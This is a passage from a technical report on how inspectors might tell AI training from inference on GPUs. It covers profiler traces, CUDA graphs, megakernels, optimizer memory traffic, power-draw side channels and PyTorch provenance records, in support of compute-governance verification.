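In Nsight Systems, the option `--cuda-graph-trace` determines how much of a graph appears in the trace. The default, `graph`, gives one entry for each replay, while `node` gives one entry for each kernel in the replay. NVIDIA's *User Guide* recommends `graph` for its lower overhead and warns that `node` "may cause significant runtime overhead".

The default could make training and inference look very similar. If a server captured Qwen3-8B's whole forward pass, each token would appear as one line instead of 293. Each of ForgeTrain's microbatches would also appear as one line, even though it includes a backward pass. The optimizer would appear separately because it isn't part of that graph, but a short sample could miss it. The `node` setting restores the kernel names, including any that contain `backward`.

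Operator labels are harder to recover because PyTorch dispatches operators only during the capture. Nsight Systems can copy the NVTX labels from the capture onto the replayed kernels, and a 2026 release extended this to more kinds of graph node, according to NVIDIA's *Get Started With Nsight Systems*. By default, though, the profiler must already be collecting data when the program builds the graph. A server may build its graphs at startup and then run for weeks, so an inspector who starts a trace later would get the kernel names without the labels. An experimental setting, `nvtx-precapture`, saves the labels, but the developer has to turn it on before the program builds its graphs.

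### XLA's command buffers

XLA also uses CUDA graphs, under the name *command buffers*. NVIDIA advises JAX developers to trace with `node`, but the kernels inside a graph are still missing some annotations because Nsight Systems doesn't fully support the way XLA uses graphs. NVIDIA plans to fix this in a later version.

For now, developers can turn the graphs off by adding `--xla_gpu_enable_command_buffer=`, with nothing after the equals sign, to the `XLA_FLAGS` environment variable. According to NVIDIA, metadata should then be available for every kernel, and the program will probably run slightly slower. This is a small request for an inspector to make, since it requires no change to the model's code and XLA should still generate much the same kernels.

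### How a megakernel works

An H100 spreads a kernel's thread blocks across 132 processors called *streaming multiprocessors* (SMs). Normally the next kernel can't start until every block of the current one has finished, so some SMs sit idle near the end of each kernel. Then the next kernel has to start up and load its weights before it can compute anything. A CUDA graph shortens these pauses but doesn't remove them.

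The pauses between kernels matter most when a model generates text for one user or a few, because each kernel does little work. A megakernel avoids these pauses by launching once and staying on all the SMs. It divides its work into small *tasks*, most of which compute one tile of one operator's output.

Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) explains how this works in an inference server for one of the company's own models. The CPU prepares a list of tasks for each SM and puts it in GPU memory. Each task is a row of 32 integers. The first is a code for one of 16 operations, such as the output projection, and the others specify details such as the layer and the tile. An SM goes through its list as follows:

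1. It reads the next task.
2. It waits until a counter in memory shows that the task's inputs are ready. It can already load weights during the wait, since they don't depend on the inputs.
3. It runs the code for that operation.
4. It adds one to another counter, which tells later tasks that this one has finished.

When the amount of work in an operation isn't known in advance, as with attention over texts of different lengths, the SMs take tasks from a shared queue.

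An inspector could learn at least as much from the task list as from a sequence of launches, since the list gives the operation and the layer. But the list doesn't appear in the trace, because to a profiler it is ordinary data in GPU memory.

### Two published megakernels

Hazy Research, a group at Stanford University, wrote an influential early megakernel by hand. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group merged the whole forward pass of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, into one kernel. An H100 can read the model's 2.48 gigabytes of weights in 740 microseconds, or about 1,350 times per second. Running the model as separate kernels, with 7 launches in each of its 16 layers and a 5-microsecond pause per launch, adds 560 microseconds and lowers the rate to about 770 passes per second. The megakernel used 78 percent of the chip's memory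 bandwidth, while vLLM and SGLang used at most 50 percent.

Cheng and colleagues' Mirage Persistent Kernel (MPK) generates megakernels automatically. A developer selects it as the backend for `torch.compile`, and MPK divides the model's operators into tasks. Qwen3-8B's 293 operators become 13,867 tasks. On an H100, 128 SMs run tasks and the other 4 run schedulers, which track finished tasks and assign new ones.

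| | Hazy Research | Mirage Persistent Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.2-1B | Five language models, including Qwen3-8B |
| Chips | H100 and B200 | A100, H100 and B200 |
| Speed compared with vLLM | Almost 2.5 times (H100), over 3.5 times (B200) | 1.0 to 1.7 times the faster of vLLM and SGLang |
| Speed compared with SGLang | Over 1.5 times on both chips | See above |

These figures are for generating one text at a time, the case that suits megakernels best. The gains were largest for small models on new chips, where the pauses take up the largest share of the time. For Qwen3-8B on the older A100, MPK reduced the time per token from 14.5 to 12.5 milliseconds.

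A megakernel may not be necessary for this kind of speed. In *Understanding GPU Megakernels*, Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) split Hazy Research's megakernel back into separate kernels with the same operator code. They used NVIDIA's *programmatic dependent launch*, which lets a kernel start up and load its weights before the previous one has finished. They also found that the original megakernel didn't guarantee that one SM would see another's finished results before using them. The separate kernels were 5.7 percent faster than a corrected megakernel and 3.4 percent slower than the original.

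The separate kernels are far better for an inspector because each has its own line in the trace, even though their start and end times may overlap. If the result holds for other models, developers will have less reason to switch to megakernels.

### What is left in the trace

Cohere's server launches its megakernel once for each generation step. On an H100, with one text at a time, it produces 292 tokens per second, 1.58 times as many as vLLM. The GPU side of the trace would have a line like this for each token:

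| Field | Value | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | One name for the whole step | The developer's choice |
| Duration | About 3.4 milliseconds | The time for all the layers together |
| Thread blocks | 132 | The number of SMs on the chip |
| Threads per block | 384 | The layout that all 16 operations share |

A megakernel's launch dimensions are much less informative than usual. In OpenXLA's GELU example, the number of blocks and threads was enough to work out the size of the array. In a megakernel, the number of blocks reveals only the type of chip, and would be the same for a model with twice as many layers. The register count is no more informative, because a megakernel has to reserve enough registers for its most demanding task.

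MPK's kernel can keep running across many tokens. It admits new requests and removes finished ones itself, so it doesn't need to return to the CPU between tokens. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, each request generated 1,024 tokens, which MPK handles with one launch instead of the roughly 300,000 that ordinary kernels would need.

Communication between chips can also disappear from the trace. Normally the CPU launches separate kernels to exchange data, and their names often show the kind of exchange. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) explains that a running megakernel can't use these kernels, so its own threads send the data. Hazy Research's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025) describes a multi-GPU megakernel in which some threads send data while others continue computing.

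### Megakernels for training

As of early December 2026, no published GPU megakernel appears to cover a whole training step. MPK's tests, Hazy Research's Llama kernel and Cohere's server are all for inference. Training has less to gain from megakernels because its matrix multiplications are usually large enough to keep the whole chip busy, and a pause of a microsecond or two between them hardly matters.

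The exception is *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) models, which include many of the leading open models. Their feed-forward layers consist of many separate networks, called experts, and a *router* sends each token to just a few of them. The experts are spread over many chips, so the chips spend a lot of time exchanging tokens. A megakernel can compute on some tokens while others are still in transit.

*Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, September 30, 2026) presents a training megakernel for MoE layers. Its forward and backward versions each combine the exchange of tokens with the experts' calculations. The backward version also recomputes some forward-pass results that the chip had no room to keep. In a test on 512 GPUs at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, the megakernel raised training throughput by 41 percent. Cursor now uses it to train its Composer model on tens of thousands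 of GPUs.

The megakernel doesn't include attention, the optimizer or the router's choice of experts, so a trace would still contain attention kernels for the forward and backward passes and some form of weight update. But Sul and colleagues cite earlier findings that MoE layers take more than half the time in large-scale training, so two kernels, alternating with more familiar ones, could take up most of a run. In one test, on a layer the size of those in Kimi K2.7, a large open model, the forward kernel took 1.3 milliseconds and the backward kernel took 2.0.

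*MegaFlux* (Yao, Hari and colleagues, October 2026) introduced another backward megakernel for MoE layers. It computes the gradients for both the inputs and the weights, but a separate launch still sums the experts' results at the end. The equivalent forward kernel comes from TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for serving language models, so an MoE megakernel's name can indicate either training or serving unless it specifies the backward pass.

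*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a prototype that its developers abandoned before it had a backward pass fit for real training. To finish it, they would also have needed new code for scheduling and communication between machines, and all these parts had to work together.

AI may reduce that effort. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) presents a system in which an AI agent turns an entire model into a megakernel and automatic checks reject invalid schedules before they run. The system targets fast text generation, but a similar one could attempt a training step.

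Another type of chip can already run a whole training step in one launch. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) describes training a small image-recognition network on the AI processor in Apple's devices. The CPU sends a batch of data and a learning rate, and the processor does the forward pass, backward pass and weight update as one job. The network reached 91 percent accuracy on handwritten digits after 300 such steps. If a GPU megakernel did the same for a language model, each training step would appear as a single line in the trace, as each generated token does in Cohere's server.

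### Recording inside a kernel

Most profilers measure a kernel as a whole. In Red Hat's tests on AMD chips, for example, the ROCm Compute Profiler measured how heavily a kernel used the matrix units and memory. Such totals could help an inspector estimate how much arithmetic a megakernel does, but they don't show the order of operations. NVIDIA's equivalent, Nsight Compute, has to run a kernel repeatedly to collect its measurements, which may not work for a megakernel that exchanges data with other chips.

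Developers can see the order of steps inside a megakernel by adding code that records the GPU's clock time at chosen points. Qiang and colleagues did this to find when each SM started loading weights and when it finished its work. In Hazy Research's megakernel, the weights for one feed-forward step typically started loading 11.5 microseconds before the preceding attention step had finished. The team measured speed in separate runs without the timestamps.

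A breakdown of the time inside a kernel can also correct estimates based on its duration. Spector and colleagues broke down a 600-microsecond forward pass on a B200. Normalization and matrix calculations took 200 microseconds; saving, waiting for and loading intermediate results took 250; and weights, synchronization and setup took the rest. An inspector who assumed that the chip was calculating the whole time would have overestimated the arithmetic by a factor of three, even before allowing for how slowly the calculations ran.

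If each task saved its operation code, layer, and start and end times, the trace would be more detailed than an ordinary one. It would also be large. For Qwen3-8B, the timestamps alone would take about 220 kilobytes per token, with two 8-byte timestamps for each of MPK's 13,867 tasks. The developer would have to add the recording code and recompile the kernel, and an inspector would need the source code that defines the operation codes to interpret them.

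## Evidence that survives when kernel names say nothing

In a trace of an XLA program full of plain `fusion` kernels, an inspector can learn little from the kernel names beyond which launches ran the same kernel. The trace still records each kernel's start time, duration, stream and launch dimensions, and perhaps its input shapes. Training involves calculations that inference doesn't need, and many of them leave a pattern in this data.

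### The arithmetic of a linear layer

A linear layer takes T tokens, each represented by d_in numbers, and produces d_out numbers for each. In symbols, Y = X·W, where X is T × d_in, the weight matrix W is d_in × d_out, and Y is T × d_out. Each number in Y is a sum of d_in products, which takes d_in multiplications and about as many additions. Y contains T·d_out numbers, so the forward pass costs

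2·T·d_in·d_out operations

The backward pass starts from dY, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, and needs two GEMMs. One computes the gradient for X, which the previous layer needs for its own backward pass. The other computes the gradient for W, which goes to the optimizer. Both use the same three dimensions as the forward GEMM, in a different order:

| GEMM | Calculation | Size of the output | Dimension summed over | Operations |
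|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Y = X·W | T × d_out | d_in | 2·T·d_in·d_out |
| Input gradient | dX = dY·Wᵀ | T × d_in | d_out | 2·T·d_in·d_out |
| Weight gradient | dW = Xᵀ·dY | d_in × d_out | T | 2·T·d_in·d_out |

With T = 8,192 and d_in = d_out = 4,096, each GEMM takes 2 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 2.75 × 10^11 operations. The backward pass takes 5.5 × 10^11, twice as many as the forward pass.

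The same rule gives an estimate for a whole model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, counts about 2 operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a batch of 8,192 tokens, that is 1.15 × 10^14 operations for the forward pass and 3.44 × 10^14 for both passes together.

A trace records time, not operations, but for large GEMMs the two match well. NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* times the four weight multiplications in one layer of a 5-billion-parameter model, with 15,872 tokens:

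| Chip and number format | Forward | Input gradients | Weight gradients | Backward time ÷ forward time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, 16-bit | 10.65 ms | 10.81 ms | 10.55 ms | 2.01 |
| B300, 16-bit | 4.20 ms | 4.29 ms | 4.27 ms | 2.04 |
| B300, 4-bit | 1.93 ms | 2.19 ms | 2.33 ms | 2.34 |

The 4-bit times include converting the inputs to that format, which is part of the reason the ratio is higher.

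In a trace without names, an inspector would look for a group of kernels that repeats once per layer, then a different group that repeats the same number of times and takes about twice as long. Processing a prompt produces only the first group.

The ratio of backward to forward work can differ from 2. The research group Epoch AI notes that it is 1 for a model's first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to, so Google's two-matrix JAX example needed three backward multiplications instead of four. The ratio is also close to 1 when developers freeze most of the weights and train only a small addition, because the frozen weights need no gradients. It rises to 3 if the program saves memory by repeating the whole forward pass during the backward pass. In the Mixture-of-Kittens megakernels, which also move data between chips, the backward kernel took only about 1.5 times as long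 as the forward one.

Duration is a much worse guide to arithmetic when a GEMM processes few tokens. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* estimates that memory bandwidth limits a 4,096 × 4,096 layer on an A100 at 128 tokens or fewer. On an H100, a layer of that size needs about 10 microseconds just to read its weights from memory. With 8 tokens, the arithmetic would take less than 0.3 microseconds at the chip's peak speed. An inspector who assumed peak speed throughout would overestimate the arithmetic by a factor of almost 40. Text generation often uses batches this small, so multiplying duration by peak speed gives only an upper limit.

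### The GEMM that sums over tokens

Of the three GEMMs in training a linear layer, only the weight gradient sums over tokens, because every token in the batch contributes to the change in each weight. When a model only runs forward, the layer's GEMM sums over input features and computes each token's result separately. So a GEMM that sums over the batch's tokens and produces an array the size of a weight matrix is very strong evidence of training.

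Attention also sums over tokens, including during inference, to combine information from different positions in a text. But its output normally has one row per token, whereas a weight gradient has no token dimension. Some alternatives to attention sum over tokens to produce a matrix without a token dimension, but this matrix is usually the size of one attention head and much smaller than a weight matrix.

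An inspector first has to work out which dimension is the number of tokens. In most language models, it is the one that stays the same from layer to layer while the others change. In NVIDIA's example, every forward GEMM has 15,872 rows in its output, one for each token. The feed-forward block's first multiplication turns 4,096 features into 16,384, and its weight gradient multiplies arrays of 4,096 × 15,872 and 15,872 × 16,384. Both of these arrays have a token dimension, and neither is a weight matrix. If the number of tokens equals both feature dimensions, the forward, input-gradient and weight-gradient GEMMs all have the same shape, so an inspector can't distinguish them this way. Comparing layers of different sizes, or batches with different numbers of tokens, would usually resolve this.

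A PyTorch trace includes tensor shapes only if the developer turned on shape recording, and even then it omits them for kernels replayed from a CUDA graph. For XLA programs, an inspector could get the shapes from the HLO.

When a trace lacks shapes, the number of thread blocks can serve as a substitute. If each block computes a 128 × 256 tile of the output, the forward GEMM in the layer with 8,192 tokens needs 64 × 16 = 1,024 blocks. The weight gradient needs 512, each of which does twice as much arithmetic. NVIDIA explains that batch size affects the number of tiles in the forward pass and the input gradient, but not in the weight gradient. Doubling the batch would therefore double the forward kernel's blocks, while the weight-gradient kernel would keep the same number and run for longer.

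This works only for kernels that launch one block per tile, which the persistent kernel in Triton's tutorial does not do. Some libraries also split a long sum among several blocks, which would increase the block count for the weight gradient.

### The optimizer's memory traffic

The optimizer does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data. Adam, for example, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. A typical setup stores these averages and a precise "master" copy of the weights as 32-bit numbers, while the gradients and the working copy of the weights are 16-bit. For each parameter, one update involves the following traffic:

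| Data | Bytes read | Bytes written |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Master weight | 4 | 4 |
| Average gradient | 4 | 4 |
| Average squared gradient | 4 | 4 |
| 16-bit working weight | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **14** |

The Adam update moves 28 bytes per parameter, or 196 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. An H200 can move about 4.8 terabytes per second, so the update would take at least 41 milliseconds if one chip held all the data. Adam performs roughly a dozen operations per parameter, which is less than one per byte moved, compared with about 1,600 per byte for the GEMM in the earlier example.

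Generating text also involves much more memory traffic than arithmetic, but nearly all of that traffic is reading. For each new token, a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights reads 14 GB of weights and writes very little, whereas half of Adam's traffic is writing. A trace doesn't record bytes, but if it includes shapes, an inspector might see a kernel with four input arrays, each with as many elements as a weight matrix. In the setup above, these would be the gradient, the master weights and the two averages.

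The optimizer's share of training time depends on how often it runs. If the chip performs 500 trillion operations per second, the forward and backward passes for 8,192 tokens take about 0.69 seconds, and the optimizer takes about 6 percent of the step. Many developers add up the gradients from several smaller batches before each update. With 16 batches of this size, the passes take 11 seconds and the optimizer's share falls below half a percent, so a short trace could easily miss it.

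Other optimizers leave different evidence. Muon, a newer one, runs several GEMMs on each weight matrix's update. These GEMMs have no token dimension, so they would also be hard to explain as inference.

### Regular steps and gradient exchange

Training repeats nearly identical steps, so the trace has a regular rhythm even when kernel names are uninformative. A public chatbot's workload is less regular, because requests arrive at different times and their prompts and answers vary in length. But generating each token is also a short, regular cycle, and a company that processes a large set of documents overnight could keep its chips as steadily busy as a training run. Rhythm is therefore weaker evidence of training than a weight gradient. It is more useful for finding where a step begins and ends, so an inspector can check what the step contains.

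When several chips train copies of the same model on different data, they have to combine their gradients before each update. They do this with *collectives*, operations in which a group of chips exchanges data. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the 16-bit gradients take up 14 GB. In the common ring method, each of eight chips sends 2 × 7/8 × 14 GB, or 24.5 GB, per update.

Inference uses collectives too. If eight chips share each layer's calculations, they typically combine partial results twice per layer. With 8,192 tokens and 4,096 features, they combine a 67 MB array each time, for a total of 4.3 GB over a 32-layer forward pass. Total traffic alone is therefore a poor test for distinguishing training from inference. However, inference traffic grows with the number of tokens, while the size of a gradient exchange depends only on the number of parameters.

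A collective is often recognizable in a trace even without its name. It typically runs on a separate stream with few thread blocks. It also finishes at nearly the same moment on every chip in the group, so traces from several chips are more informative than a trace from one.

### What each optimization removes

These signals depend on different parts of the trace, so the optimizations covered earlier affect them differently. The table assumes that the profiler records each CUDA graph replay as a single line and that a hypothetical megakernel covers the whole training step.

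| Signal | Fusion | Merged phases | CUDA graph | Megakernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass about twice as long as forward | Survives | Blurred, but the total is unchanged | Lost if one graph covers both passes | Lost |
| GEMM that sums over tokens | Survives if shapes are available | Survives if shapes are available | Lost | Lost |
| Optimizer's memory traffic | Survives | Spread over the backward pass | Survives if the optimizer is outside the graph | Lost from the trace |
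| Regular steps | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives if each step is a separate launch |
| Gradient exchange | Survives | Survives | Survives if it is outside the graph | Lost from the trace |

Fusion removes the least evidence, because the large GEMMs still do the same arithmetic and even a fully fused Adam kernel has to read its stored data and write it back. An inefficient optimizer goes over the weights several times and moves more than 28 bytes per parameter, and fusion only reduces this to about 28 bytes.

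Tracing a CUDA graph kernel by kernel recovers durations and launch dimensions, but not tensor shapes. A megakernel has no separate kernels to trace. During training, the chip would still read and write the optimizer's data and send gradients to other chips, which would affect memory counters, network traffic and power draw. Several research teams have tried to identify workloads from such measurements without using kernel names.

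### Basic telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings every second, which doesn't noticeably slow a chip down. They did this during 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models with up to eight chips in a machine. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A *random forest*, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, was 98.2 percent accurate at identifying whether a 30-second window came from training. That figure covers all the runs, including 421 of deliberately disguised training. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows.

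The classifier was also at least 99.4 percent accurate on a GPU model left out of its training data. It did worse on some unfamiliar disguises, detecting between 43 and 87 percent of disguised training in the hardest group. But it detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips.

Rahman and Tajdari say the classifier learned to recognize the collectives in training runs that split a model's weights among chips. None of its nine readings measures traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, so it must have detected the collectives indirectly, plausibly through dips in power or utilization while chips wait for data.

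A separate test in the same study shows why a single snapshot isn't enough to identify training. The researchers measured *arithmetic intensity*, or operations per byte of memory traffic, for 286 non-training configurations on an H100. In 101 of them (35 percent), it fell within the range for training. Language models reading prompts in 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly, as the arithmetic of the linear layer suggests. A forward GEMM has the same intensity whether or not it is part of training, so the classifier has to rely on changes over time.

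In a real data center, the false-alarm rate matters as much as accuracy. It was 3.06 percent, so if 10,000 chips were all doing inference, the classifier would label about 300 of them as training in any given window. Inspectors could require several alarms in a row, but that would help less if the same workloads kept causing the errors. The study also didn't test inference servers with many simultaneous users, which such chips would most likely be running.

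### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current going into a single H200 with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and senses changes in current through the magnetic field. They took about 10 million samples per second for five seconds per recording. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads.

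The random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. Very fast sampling was unnecessary because almost all the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz. At 1/256 of the original sampling rate, accuracy was still almost 95 percent.

The optimizer update was the most recognizable part of training. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute this to its dependence on memory bandwidth, which makes it electrically quieter than the GEMMs before it. The effect of its 28 bytes of memory traffic per parameter is therefore visible from outside the chip. The classifier was tested on four disguises it hadn't seen, and it detected at least 99 percent of training under three of them and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the optimizer's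 brief dip in current raised the fourth rate to at least 98 percent.

Two features of the test limit how well its results apply to real data centers. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, but steps in a large training run can take longer than five seconds. The inference recordings contained only *prefill*, in which a model reads a prompt, and no *decoding*, in which it writes an answer one token at a time. Prefill is harder than decoding to distinguish from training, but a chatbot's chips also spend much of their time decoding.

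### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asked whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. The experiment recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, using the same type of coil. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work (prefill, decoding and idle time) that included no training workloads. The detector then flagged whatever looked different.

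The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. When run as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was decoding for only half an hour of that time and idle for the rest. It raised none during decoding. With so little data, the true rate could still be as high as six an hour, which would be impractical for a data center with thousands of chips.

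An alarm shows only that the chip is running undeclared work, which may or may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a run that computed weight updates and then discarded them, so current alone couldn't show whether a model had changed. The reference recordings also have to cover every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left prefill out, the detector flagged all of it. A detector fitted to one day's decoding flagged 29 percent of the decoding from other days, so recordings from a single day weren't enough. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no training took place during the reference recordings, because otherwise the detector would learn to accept it.

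Kimpson also tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One labeled every window of declared prefill as training, while the other did so for only 2.4 percent. Both had been accurate on their original data. The new recordings came from the same type of chip, but the main AI workload was a different model, with only 168 million parameters, and the measurement setup differed slightly. A classifier's accuracy in one study therefore only weakly predicts its accuracy on another company's software.

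Power draw is also a rough guide to how much arithmetic a chip has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation could be hidden from an energy measurement. On NVIDIA's A100, it was up to 116 percent of the most the chip could have done in its declared number format. Energy per operation varies with the number format, clock speed and values being multiplied, which a power meter doesn't measure. The figure fell to 5.9 percent if inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions.

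### Counters inside each kernel

Hardware counters can restore some of the information that a trace without shapes leaves out, because they measure a kernel's operations as well as its memory traffic. A GEMM performs two operations for every step of the sum behind each output number, so

length of the sum = operations ÷ (2 × output numbers)

In a layer that processes 8,192 tokens, the forward GEMM writes 33.6 million numbers, each a sum of 4,096 products. The weight gradient performs the same number of operations but writes only 16.8 million numbers, so each is a sum of 8,192 products, one per token. An inspector could therefore identify a weight gradient from two counters, one for operations and one for memory writes, as long as the kernel was a single GEMM that wrote its result to memory once.

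*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses counters to check claims about a model's size. The accompanying code, from sept-usc, measures the arithmetic and memory traffic of individual kernels, then searches for model dimensions that fit the measurements but contradict the claim. It was tested on versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, running on an H100 and two consumer cards, with claims 25 percent above and below the real size. The tests ran only inference, so they don't show how well the method would recognize training.

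Wave depends on Nsight Compute, so an inspector could run it only on a short sample. For a megakernel, the counters would add up the operations and output of many GEMMs, so the formula would no longer give the length of any one sum.

*ShadowScope* (2025) uses counters to check whether someone has tampered with a kernel, by comparing its behavior with a trusted earlier run. An inspector could use a similar check to confirm that a kernel with an uninformative name is one the developer has already explained. However, recompiling the model could change the kernel, and the inspector would then need a new reference.

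### Calls to the driver

The operating system can also provide evidence about the workload. *Fingeprinting GPU workloads with eBPF* (Gogela, 2025) recorded when and how often programs called functions in NVIDIA's driver, using eBPF, a Linux feature for attaching small monitoring programs to a running system. Gogela reports that the patterns distinguished training, inference and cryptocurrency mining "with high accuracy", but the conference abstract gives no figures.

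Programs on NVIDIA chips can usually launch kernels without calling the operating system's driver each time, so the pattern of driver calls probably reflects setup and memory allocation more than individual launches. If so, CUDA graphs and megakernels might change that pattern less than they change a trace, but Gogela doesn't report testing either one.

All these methods require an inspector to trust the readings or measure them independently. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) studied what an inspector can still detect when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. They gave GPUs timed calculations and used delays in the answers to detect other activity. This can show that a chip is busy, but not whether it is training.

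### The missing tests on compiled models

None of these studies reports results for models compiled with `torch.compile`, XLA or TensorRT, or for megakernels. Rahman and Tajdari implemented their disguised workloads in PyTorch and list custom CUDA kernels as a gap. Kimpson's AI workloads all used the same small PyTorch model. The reported accuracies may therefore not hold for the heavily optimized software that large AI companies run.

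Compilation should preserve the main physical differences, because a compiled training step still has to compute weight gradients and read and write optimizer state. But it could change the patterns a classifier has learned. Fusion shortens the memory-heavy stretches between GEMMs, and CUDA graphs remove idle gaps. A megakernel that computes while it exchanges data could also smooth out the dips that may have helped Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognize training on several chips.

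Kimpson's method might be even more sensitive to such changes, since it flags anything unlike the reference recordings. A company that upgraded its compiler could be flagged while still serving the same model. Researchers could measure the effect by recording one model in eager mode, after compilation and with CUDA graphs, then testing a detector fitted to one set of recordings on the other two.

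## Compiler records that map kernels back to operators

Timings, counters and power draw let an inspector infer what a kernel probably does. A graph compiler must track which operators go into each kernel it generates, and if it also saves this information, an inspector can look the kernel up. The saved file or annotation is a *provenance record*, and using it to assign a kernel to its operators is *attribution*. XLA attaches its records to HLO instructions, and TensorRT stores them in engines that developers build with detailed verbosity. PyTorch can write very thorough records, but only if the developer turns them on.

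### PyTorch's provenance tracking

PyTorch's *TorchInductor and AOTInductor Provenance Tracking* (2026) describes a feature that needs two environment variables and no change to the model's code. `INDUCTOR_PROVENANCE=1` makes Inductor record where each kernel came from, and `TORCH_TRACE` names a folder for the log. After the run, the developer passes the log to `tlparse`, a separate tool that converts it into web pages and these files:

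| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `before_pre_grad_graph.txt` | The graph that Inductor received |
| `after_post_grad_graph.txt` | The graph after decomposition and optimization |
| `inductor_output_code.txt`, or `inductor_aot_wrapper_code.txt` for AOTInductor | The generated code |
| `inductor_provenance_tracking_node_mappings.json` | Links between the nodes of both graphs and the kernels |
| `inductor_provenance_tracking_kernel_stack_traces.json` | The lines of the developer's source code behind each kernel |

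The `grad` in the first two names refers to AOTAutograd, the stage that builds the backward pass when there is one. A model compiled only for inference also has both graphs, so their names don't indicate training.

`tlparse` can show the two graphs and the generated code side by side, with matching lines highlighted. This is much more informative than a kernel's name. For example, the name of AMD's second RMSNorm kernel did not show its extra addition, but in the graph every addition is a separate node. An inspector could see how many additions there are, in what order they run and where their inputs come from.

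A model often calls the same kernel in many places, for example once in every layer. PyTorch tells these calls apart with a number called a *debug handle*, which it adds to the kernel's name after a colon, as in the documentation's examples ending in `:1` and `:467`. The handle lets an inspector find the source lines for one particular call rather than for all of them together. It also appears in a comment in the generated code, but compilation to machine code removes comments. The GPU side of a trace will therefore probably show only the plain kernel name, and an inspector would have to match launches to calls by counting them.

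Tracking covers Triton kernels, C++ kernels for the CPU, and *combo kernels*, which run several independent calculations in one launch. The documentation doesn't mention calls to vendor libraries, which do most of the arithmetic in a language model. However, Chu and Li explain that PyTorch's profiler can still tag these calls as it does in eager mode, because PyTorch dispatches them one operator at a time even in compiled code.

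A request for these files has to use the settings for the developer's version of PyTorch. In 2025, when the feature was still a prototype, PyTorch's instructions were to set `TORCH_COMPILE_DEBUG=1` and `TORCH_LOGS="+inductor"` instead of `INDUCTOR_PROVENANCE`.

### From a kernel in the trace to an operator

Somebody still has to connect the compiler's files to the launches in a trace. Tools that do this for compiled PyTorch models are new. In November 2024, the developers of *DeepContext* (2024), a profiler for deep learning, were still leaving support for `torch.compile` to future work. Chu and Li's tool, Operator Profiler, followed in 2026. It tries three sources of evidence for each kernel, starting with the most reliable:

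| Evidence | How it identifies the operator | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.profiler` tags | CUPTI attaches an operator's tag to every kernel it launches | High |
| NVTX ranges | An operator's range was open when the CPU launched the kernel | Medium |
| Inductor's fusion records | The kernel's name appears in the generated code, next to a list of operators | Medium |

The output gives the evidence for each kernel's label. In the GPT-2 run, for example, one 32.7-microsecond GEMM is labeled `aten::mm_26`, with method `nvtx` and confidence `medium`. Kernels that fail all three tests go into a separate list.

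Operator Profiler finds every NVTX range that was open when the kernel launched. It works outward from the innermost range until it reaches a label that isn't an operator, such as `ProfilerStep#0`. If it passes more than one operator on the way, it marks the kernel as fused. An ordinary GEMM can also get this mark, because `aten::linear` calls `aten::mm` internally and both ranges are open when the GEMM launches.

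The fusion records come from `output_code.py`, a file of generated code that Inductor saves in debug mode. A comment before each kernel call lists the original operators. Operator Profiler uses these comments to label kernels for which it has no other evidence, and to complete the list of operators for kernels that already have a label. It never overrides a tag or a range. It looks up comments by kernel name, so the names must be distinct. If a developer turned off `unique_kernel_names` and every kernel were named `triton_`, that name would match every comment in the file.

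### Matching separate runs

Operator Profiler also adds hardware counters to each operator, which takes several runs of the program. One run records the `torch.profiler` tags. A second run, under Nsight Systems, records the timeline and reuses the kernels that Inductor compiled for the first run. Nsight Compute then repeats the whole workload four to eight more times to collect 20 counters.

Chu and Li combine these runs by matching kernels by name and order, so the fifth launch of a kernel in one run corresponds to the fifth launch of the same kernel in another. The clocks of the two Nsight tools drift apart by 10 to 100 microseconds per kernel, and the error accumulates. GPT-2's GEMMs took 67 microseconds on average, so matching by time would soon pick the wrong kernel.

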